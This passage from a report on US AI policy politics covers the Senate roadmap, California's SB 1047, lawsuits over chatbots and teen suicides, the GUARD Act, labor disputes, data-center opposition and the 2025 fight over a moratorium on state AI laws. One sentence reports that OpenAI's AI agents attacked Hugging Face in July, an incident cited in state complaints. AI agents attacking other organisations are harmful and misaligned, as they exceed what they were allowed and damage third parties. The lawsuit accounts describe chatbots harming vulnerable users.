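| Security specialists | Stronger enforcement of export controls | Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more staff and better computers |
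| Consumer and privacy groups | A national privacy law | Support for a "strong comprehensive" law |
| Some frontier-safety specialists | Licenses for the most capable models | Work out when to require tests before release; nothing on licenses |
| Civil-rights groups | Mandatory tests before and after AI systems go into use | Look for gaps in existing law and add requirements case by case "if necessary" |
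| Unions | The right to bargain over AI and limits on surveillance at work | Consult unions and retrain workers |
| SAG-AFTRA | A federal right in one's voice and likeness | Consider whether a law is needed |

Requests for public money survived best, and the largest came from the commission that Schmidt had chaired. Senators heard from unions, civil-rights groups and Hollywood before writing their document, but its main spending figure came from the security specialists of 2021.

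A fairly innocent explanation is that the senators were looking for points of agreement. Nobody at the forums stood to lose from a bigger research budget, while employers stood to lose if unions could bargain over software. When people with opposed interests seek consensus, they tend to drop whatever any of them strongly dislikes, and somebody always dislikes regulation. The privacy law is a partial exception, because many companies also wanted one national standard. Even the $32 billion was only a recommendation, and Congress never appropriated it.

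Civil rights and privacy groups that had lost out in the Senate's AI roadmap criticised it. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a guest at the first forum, called it "scant on details" in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). The ACLU (2024) complained that the senators had barely acknowledged the evidence on civil rights that it and others had provided. On 20 May the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" with their own evidence and proposals. Public Knowledge was milder, calling the roadmap an important step that left key questions open. Libertarians were more positive, and Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* said that people who dislike regulation should be somewhat pleased.

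Schumer answered that he had never meant the roadmap to produce legislation by itself. Lawfare reported that he expected committees to use it and pass bipartisan bills before the end of the year, but Congress passed no general AI law in 2024.

The roadmap is also a rough test of the charge against the Horizon fellows. Three of the four senators who wrote it had a fellow in their office, but it does not include licensing, the policy that worried Raji most. If the fellows were supposed to secure licensing, they failed. The senators did ask committees to assess the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and to consider rules based on what a model can do. The fellows may have helped to get those subjects taken seriously.

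### California's SB 1047

With Congress stuck, frontier-safety specialists put much of their effort into California. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that no company was known to have reached. According to Chun and colleagues, a developer of such a model would have had to:

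- write and follow a safety plan, and update it every year
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire outside auditors every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules, and the bill would have protected employees who reported violations. Wiener made substantial concessions, dropping a proposed state office for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to act before any harm had happened.

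The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California, which campaigns on inequality. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers, supported it because they feared AI could cause a catastrophe. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Elon Musk also supported it. The sponsors and supporters shared no obvious policy core belief, in Sabatier's sense.

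Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm, many start-ups and several prominent researchers opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, said they could not shut down copies they no longer controlled. Other opponents feared that companies would leave the state or that only the largest companies could afford to comply.

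OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though some accounts list it as a supporter. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier models should come from Washington. The confusion may come from OpenAI's support that summer for a different California bill, on labels for AI-generated content. Kwon's position was formally consistent with Altman's testimony, which had also called for a federal regulator. But Altman had asked for licenses, which SB 1047 did not require. Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

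SB 1047 had plenty of what Yandle called "Baptists", who support a regulation on moral grounds, but hardly any "bootleggers", who profit from it. Critics warned that the bill would favor a few technology giants, but most of the giants fought it. Musk might have liked to see OpenAI constrained, although his own AI company would have faced the same rules. Under Yandle's theory, a bill without a strong commercial backer should fail, and SB 1047 did, after passing both houses.

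Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to rules based only on a model's size and computing power, and wanted the state to consider whether a system makes critical decisions or operates in risky settings. Montgomery had argued much the same for IBM in 2023, and so had many civil-rights groups. It is hard to know whether this was Newsom's main reason, because many donors and allies had asked for a veto.

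Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had campaigned for two of them, which limited the use of digital copies of performers. The union had also joined the broad coalition behind the bill he vetoed, but it succeeded on its own issue, where it could explain exactly whom the law would protect.

### How early agreement became partisan

Much of the disagreement over AI policy in 2023 and 2024 did not follow party lines. Democrats were on both sides of SB 1047, and Blumenthal and Hawley worked together on licensing. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines earlier state lawmaking to explain why. It uses a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and four case studies of legislatures regulating AI between 2019 and 2022.

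In the survey, 65 percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

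The cases followed a similar pattern:

- **Idaho, 2019.** The bill covered software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. When colleagues disputed that racial bias was a problem, he kept only a demand for transparency, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.
- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties backed a law that made employers get applicants' consent before using AI to judge video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report the race of applicants.
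- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance companies against civil-rights and consumer groups. It passed on a party-line vote.
- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing won Republican votes, some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, while the companies that made the software had few allies.

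Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind some of these results "subsystem shopping". An advocate looks for the policy area with the most favorable politics and attaches the issue to it. This differs from looking for a better venue, because the same legislature may vote on the issue whichever area it is attached to. In Colorado, a bill's sponsors included schools as well as the police, which made it partly an education bill. A bill about the police alone would probably have set off the usual argument over crime. Industry lobbyists did something similar in Congress in 2024 when they moved the argument from dangerous products to competition with China.

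Unlike SB 1047, the Idaho bill had support from an industry that stood to profit from it. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software was supposed to help courts do. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that industries threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation.

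The study also warns that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step toward more regulation, while Republicans may accept it to avoid more. The Senate roadmap, full of things to "consider" and "explore", looks like an example, though the study does not cover Congress. Its evidence is also limited, because only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey replied and the case studies leave out every bill that failed.

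The AI debate in Congress was already becoming more contentious. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

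## 2023 to 2026: children, work and electricity bills

While the parties were beginning to divide over Biden's order, child-safety groups, unions and homeowners' associations found their own reasons to get involved in AI policy. Few had taken a position on chip controls or human extinction, but they already worked on children's safety, wages or land use, and AI had begun to affect all three.

### Parents sue the chatbot companies

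In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. As Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026), Garcia claimed that the company had failed to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which drew him away from his family, and had not responded adequately when he began to write about harming himself. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, who now work at Google.

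More families sued, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who filed a lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted them (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. His parents say those warnings were easy to bypass.

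Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) counted at least ten known suits against the two companies by the end of 2025. Six of the ten people at the center of these suits were adults, although politicians talked mostly about children.

Families could sue under existing laws on negligence or defective products without waiting for Congress to act. Some want changes to the product as well as damages. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, are asking for limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, as LBCI reported in *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

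Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed, together with its founders and Google, to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public at the time, and the settlement meant no jury would decide whether the companies were to blame. OpenAI is still fighting the cases against it, many of which California's courts have combined into one proceeding. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

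Some of the newer suits concern violence against other people. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier after its systems flagged it for gun violence, but did not tell the police. Seven families sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's public-relations executives overruled staff who wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI says this is false, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), and wants the first seven cases heard in Canada.

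State attorneys general then joined in. Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of these attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans. They mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states shared lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in their complaints.

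Parts of those complaints concern the safety of OpenAI's models more than children. The states cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI rushed out models without enough safety testing. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in July, when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Frontier-safety specialists had failed to get such worries into law with SB 1047, but state courts will now hear them in cases about misleading customers.

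### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

Garcia and the Raines testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots. In October, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots. Their 2023 plan to license AI companies had not advanced, but the full committee approved this bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, with several parents of dead or injured children present.

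According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the approved version would:

- ban companion chatbots for under-18s and make providers check users' ages
- create criminal fines of $250,000 per offense for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or push them toward self-harm
- stop chatbots from posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
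- require a notice at the start of each conversation that the user is talking to a machine.

Senators had already narrowed the bill. An earlier draft would have required age checks for AI systems generally and made it a crime to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, still urged the committee to reject the bill, citing privacy, free speech and innovation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported in *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, shared some of the privacy concerns but voted yes.

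For religious and family-policy conservatives, the GUARD Act continued earlier work. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which praised the vote, grew out of a 1960s campaign by clergy against pornography. Conservative groups had recently persuaded many states to require pornography sites to check users' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. The bill would apply much the same requirement to chatbots.

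Religious and pro-family concerns about AI also extended beyond children. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges for human dignity and labor, as industrialization had in Leo XIII's time. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said President Trump needed to hear from "the pro-family and child-safety movement, religious Americans, and workers" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

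Senators disagree about the remedy. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, voted for the GUARD Act but introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which centers on parent-managed accounts. In June two of the CHATBOT Act's sponsors, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader set of safety and privacy rules described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A month later Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill against chatbots that encourage self-harm or act out romances with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

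This is close to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The child-protection frame brought the issue to a judiciary committee and to attorneys general, and no senator on the committee wanted to vote against it. But the order of events differed from their account, because parents went to court first and their cases supplied much of the new frame.

Companies have also responded more quietly than by open opposition. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. The definition of a "companion" chatbot is a likely source of the kind of commercial gain Yandle described.

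### Writers, actors and other workers

Film and television writers took up the issue of AI before the parents did. The Writers Guild went on strike on 2 May 2023, mainly over pay in the streaming era, but also because its members feared that studios would have software write first drafts and pay people less to fix them. After 148 days it won a contract with several AI clauses. Studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. They also may not require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI.

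Actors in SAG-AFTRA struck from July to November. Studios now need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of that actor and must pay for its use. They must also notify the union if they want to use a wholly synthetic performer.

Collective bargaining needs no vote in Congress, but a contract protects only the workers it covers, and neither contract stopped studios from using AI. Creative workers turned to copyright law for wider protection. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* followed in December. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so authors were paid for the piracy but did not win the right to refuse such training.

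The demand for rights over one's voice and face has more commercial support. The NO FAKES Act, which Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right against unauthorised digital copies. SAG-AFTRA, the record companies, YouTube and OpenAI support it. Its supporters, unlike those of SB 1047, include groups that stand to gain commercially as well as people who back it on principle.

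In October 2025 the AFL-CIO labor federation published a program that called for stronger bargaining rights over technology, limits on surveillance and automated management, protection of creative work, better training, and a role for workers in the design of AI systems. Crystal Weise of the federation's Tech Institute repeated its central demand, protection at the federal, state and local levels, in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (April 2026). Unions oppose federal preemption for the same reason.

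Unions have had less success with governors than with studios. In 2025, California's legislature passed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He had already vetoed two Teamsters-backed bills, in 2023 and 2024, that would have required a human operator in large self-driving trucks.

### What the job figures show

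Many workers fear that AI will replace them, and the evidence is mixed. In August 2025 three Stanford economists used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment in this group had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Two months later Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole labor market and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release.

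Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to AI, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

AI's effect on jobs was still unclear in mid-2026. In a ChinaTalk interview with Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, the host Jordan Schneider pointed out that American unemployment remained low. Leicht said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes, because it made a convenient story. He also thought the public data were too patchy to settle the question. AI companies know whether customers use their models to help workers or replace them, but governments mostly don't.

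Leicht still thinks the threat to junior office workers is real. Much of their work is repetitive and can be done well by AI agents, and firms hire them partly to train future senior staff. Any one firm can save money by skipping a year of hiring and hoping that others will do the training, but if every firm does this, none will have experienced staff later. He tentatively favors a subsidy for hiring young workers, though he worries that it could preserve jobs the economy no longer needs.

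### Data centers and electricity bills

The fastest-growing opposition to AI is to data centers. According to Tafani's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, environmental, conservation and homeowners' groups in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, formed the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023. Residents elsewhere soon took similar complaints about noise, water, land and electricity prices to county boards and zoning hearings. They usually want officials to refuse a permit or pause all construction.

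Most published counts of this opposition come from Data Center Watch, which is run by the research firm 10a Labs. It counts data center projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition.

| Period | Projects | Investment affected |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | at least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
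| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, as Rogelberg reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). It had barely grown by the second quarter, to 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

Data on canceled projects suggest that the movement had not peaked, although the quarterly figures might suggest otherwise. Heatmap Pro, a data service that counts only projects canceled after local opposition, found six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The projects canceled in the first nine months of 2026 were worth at least $260 billion, and about half of that total came between July and September, according to Random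 Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Some projects that stalled in the spring may have been canceled in the summer.

Neither count proves that opposition was the cause. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported another research firm's estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due to open in 2026 would open late or never, partly because developers could not get enough power or grid equipment. A developer that withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt site in Wake County, North Carolina, cited changes to zoning rules, but residents had also been protesting and petitioning for months.

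Opponents do not always stop a data center. Local people voted against a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, but construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The developer had sued, and the township settled.

State legislatures became involved in early 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted more than 300 data-center bills in the first six weeks, and proposals from both parties for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a ban. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. South Carolina Republicans sponsored a bill to restrict tax breaks for data centers. The national organisations Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have also backed a coalition of about 500 groups.

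Data centers' effect on household bills is less certain than either side suggests. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers. Large new demand can also raise wholesale prices, which utilities pay generators and later pass on to customers. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale prices by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover local wires, repairs and other costs.

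Evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of one capacity auction to data-center demand. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that retail prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on local rules about who pays and on whether there is spare capacity.

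Most ratepayers went first to county boards, which can block construction, although Baumgartner and Jones's account would lead one to expect them to go to state utility regulators. But in Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the utility commission in November 2025 after bills had risen sharply.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, took the demand for a pause to Congress. Their 2026 bill would stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill had almost no chance of passing. But it turned the construction pause, a local planning tool, into a way to bargain over AI in general, since companies would have to accept national rules before building again.

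### The industry's answer

In November 2025 a group of companies launched the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Its co-chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana. They argue that data centers create good jobs and that America must either win the AI race or "allow China to export the technology of the future", as Axios reported in *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*.

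The members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen's investment firm, but also ExxonMobil and five power companies. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so data centers give them a reason to build more.

Building a data center can employ thousands of people at one site, far more than the finished center needs. Many building-trades unions support the projects because of these construction jobs. Several of those unions belong to the AFL-CIO, which wants limits on AI at work. Labor is therefore a less reliable ally for data-center opponents than its criticism of AI might suggest.

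Some companies have offered to pay more of the cost. Meta agreed to buy power for its Louisiana site from Entergy, which claims the payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Both companies belong to the coalition, so the figure would be more credible if the state's regulators confirmed it. Trump was less conciliatory, saying that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, claimed that Chinese money was funding national opposition groups, but experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of this.

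### Why neighbors organise first

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with only a little to gain from a policy rarely organise, because each can leave the work to others. People with a lot at stake are more likely to act. Someone who lives beside a proposed data center may lose sleep or water pressure, or see their house fall in value, and can object at a hearing before a board that has the power to reject the project. Someone who would benefit from slightly better AI doesn't know which building runs it and will not attend a county meeting to defend it.

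National averages hide local harms. Tom's Hardware reported that residents learned from their low water pressure that a data center project had used 29 million gallons. Sam Altman has said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, which may be true, but that comparison does not measure a data center's effect on the local water supply.

The bereaved parents could also blame a particular product and company. A graduate who was never hired usually cannot tell whether AI was the reason, and has nobody to sue. This may be why people outside unions have so far organised less over fear of job loss than over chatbots or data centers.

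Schattschneider's account explains little of this. The parents and the neighbors got involved over harms that affected them, without needing a losing side in Washington to recruit them. National organisations joined them later.

Olson's argument does not explain why data centers attract more resistance than car plants, which are also large and noisy. Egan, writing for the market-research firm Industrial Info Resources, sees the resistance as ordinary opposition to development, like earlier opposition to fracking, wind farms and power lines. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the buildings as a proxy for wider worries about AI and jobs. Leicht thinks both explanations are partly right. People know what a car plant is for and that it brings work, and car plants never spread across the country as fast as data centers have.

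If Egan is right, the companies should be able to settle most disputes with quieter cooling systems and generous payments to towns. Leicht expects payments to win over many immediate neighbors but doubts that they will win over state politicians, who can point to a data center in their own state when they talk about money, outside influence and AI.

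## 2025: the fight over blocking state AI laws

The parents, performers and unions who wanted limits on AI had mostly worked separately before May 2025. That month, Republicans in Congress tried to block states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, which gave these groups the same proposal to oppose.

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back burdensome new AI rules, both federal and state. He modeled it on a 1998 law that kept states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. Senator Ted Cruz took up the phrase at a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, when he asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. One of them, Sam Altman, had asked senators for a licensing agency two years earlier.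 He wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but said that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me" (Hendrix 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

Three days after the hearing, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium into the year's main budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term could cover much ordinary software that scores or sorts people. The ban would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones. The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) reported that legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year.

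The committee approved the bill 30 to 24 on party lines after Democrats failed to remove the moratorium. Republicans then exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties from it, and the House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May.

Sponsors had good reasons to choose this bill. As a budget reconciliation bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. Most legislation needs 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster. The bill also contained President Trump's tax cuts, which few Republicans wanted to endanger, and its 940 pages made a short passage on AI easy to overlook. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote against the next version if the moratorium stayed.

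### The link to broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike from a reconciliation bill any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose. A plain ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends money, so on 5 June Cruz replaced it with a requirement that states pause their AI regulations if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. The money would come through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas.

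In principle, a state could now keep its laws and give up the money. The $500 million came to only $10 million a state if divided equally, which California could easily have refused. But Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of BEAD's funding at risk. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios (2025) that the administration could withdraw existing grants and restart them only if states agreed to the pause.

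The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, first accepted Cruz's text and then asked for a rewrite. Experts disagreed about the new version of 27 June. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought it dealt with nearly every problem the center had found concerning existing grants. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in *The AI moratorium* that both existing and new funding were still potentially at stake. That uncertainty gave senators from rural states reason to worry.

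### The case for a moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium argued that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed it, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post written just after the vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association wanted consistent rules for companies and courts. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, thought a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", which have the least money for lawyers.

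Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination "turns AI into the left's DEI police", and that SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom had vetoed, would have crippled American AI. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argued more generally that when a state regulates how companies develop frontier models, it affects commerce far beyond its borders, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

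That is a serious argument about models. But the moratorium also covered state rules on how local landlords screen tenants and how self-driving trucks operate on the state's own roads, and the argument is much weaker for those.

Thierer pointed out that states could still use existing laws on civil rights, product defects and unfair business practices. He was right about general laws, but the House text would also have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said nobody wanted the pause to last ten years and that Congress needed to "get its act together" and write national rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's legislature, replied that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate the internet, social media and privacy. R Street itself acknowledged that Congress's failure to pass a privacy law hung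 over its attempts at AI legislation.

A moratorium also had Democratic support. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, favored one lasting two to four years, even though he had signed the law that Cruz disliked.

### One proposal, many threatened laws

Opposition grew through June. Forty state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected. The governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, supported the rest of the bill but wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years.

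On 30 June, Cantwell's staff published the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which collected statements from a wide range of opponents, including one signed by more than 130 organisations. The main opponents each feared losing something different.

| Opponents | What the moratorium put at risk |
|---|---|
| Attorneys general and state legislators | Hundreds of existing and pending laws, and their power to write more |
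| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | State rules on chatbots and social media |
| Musicians and other performers | Laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation |
| Dockworkers and other union members | State limits on automation and AI at work |
| Road-safety campaigners | State rules for self-driving vehicles |
| Frontier-safety groups | State bills on the most capable models, such as New York's RAISE Act |
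| Populist conservatives | The states' ability to restrain large technology companies |

The moratorium's sponsors wrote it broadly so that companies would not have to fight each state law separately, but that breadth also gave the defenders of all those laws a shared reason to oppose it. A dockworker, for example, has no obvious reason to campaign for a singer's rights over her voice. Normally, the singer would have to persuade him, perhaps by offering to support something he wanted. The moratorium made that bargaining unnecessary because deleting the same few lines would protect both of them.

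Some opponents cared more about the principle than about a particular law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to blocking state AI laws when Congress had no comprehensive rules of its own. The media ministry of the United Church of Christ opposed the moratorium along with other parts of the budget bill. Cantwell told the Senate that even the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were on the same side.

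The industry was divided too. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it in the *New York Times*. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, this reportedly annoyed the White House.

Frontier-safety groups often used other people's arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation talked to senators about states' rights, jobs and online safety. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on conservative channels to remind viewers of past warnings, including some from Cruz, about AI "going rogue". But *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, whose author worries mainly about catastrophic risks, observed that hardly anyone mentioned those risks in the final debate.

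### The deal that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had denounced the moratorium on 18 June alongside Cantwell and the attorneys general of both their states. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise under which the pause would last five years and states could keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

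According to Reason, the exemption protected those laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". LawAI warned that this wording would lead to lawsuits and leave the laws Blackburn cared about exposed. The 130 organisations explained that the laws were at risk because states had written many of them specifically for algorithms and AI, so they burdened AI systems by design. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which supported the moratorium, disagreed with LawAI and pointed to the wider exemption for general laws. Because the wording was new, nobody could know how judges would interpret it.

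Advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. The same morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with close ties to the Trump administration, told Steve Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon, a former White House strategist, gave him an hour of his show *War Room* to attack it. Davis claims that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet, since a public endorsement might have brought wavering Republicans into line, and Trump never gave one.

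At about 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew, saying the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to delete the moratorium.

It is hard to say who changed Blackburn's mind. The most detailed account, Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, relies heavily on Bannon and Davis, who readily took credit. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gave much of the credit to LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. These accounts are compatible. LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to think the deal would not protect Tennessee's musicians, and Bannon's listeners made it politically damaging to keep.

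### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

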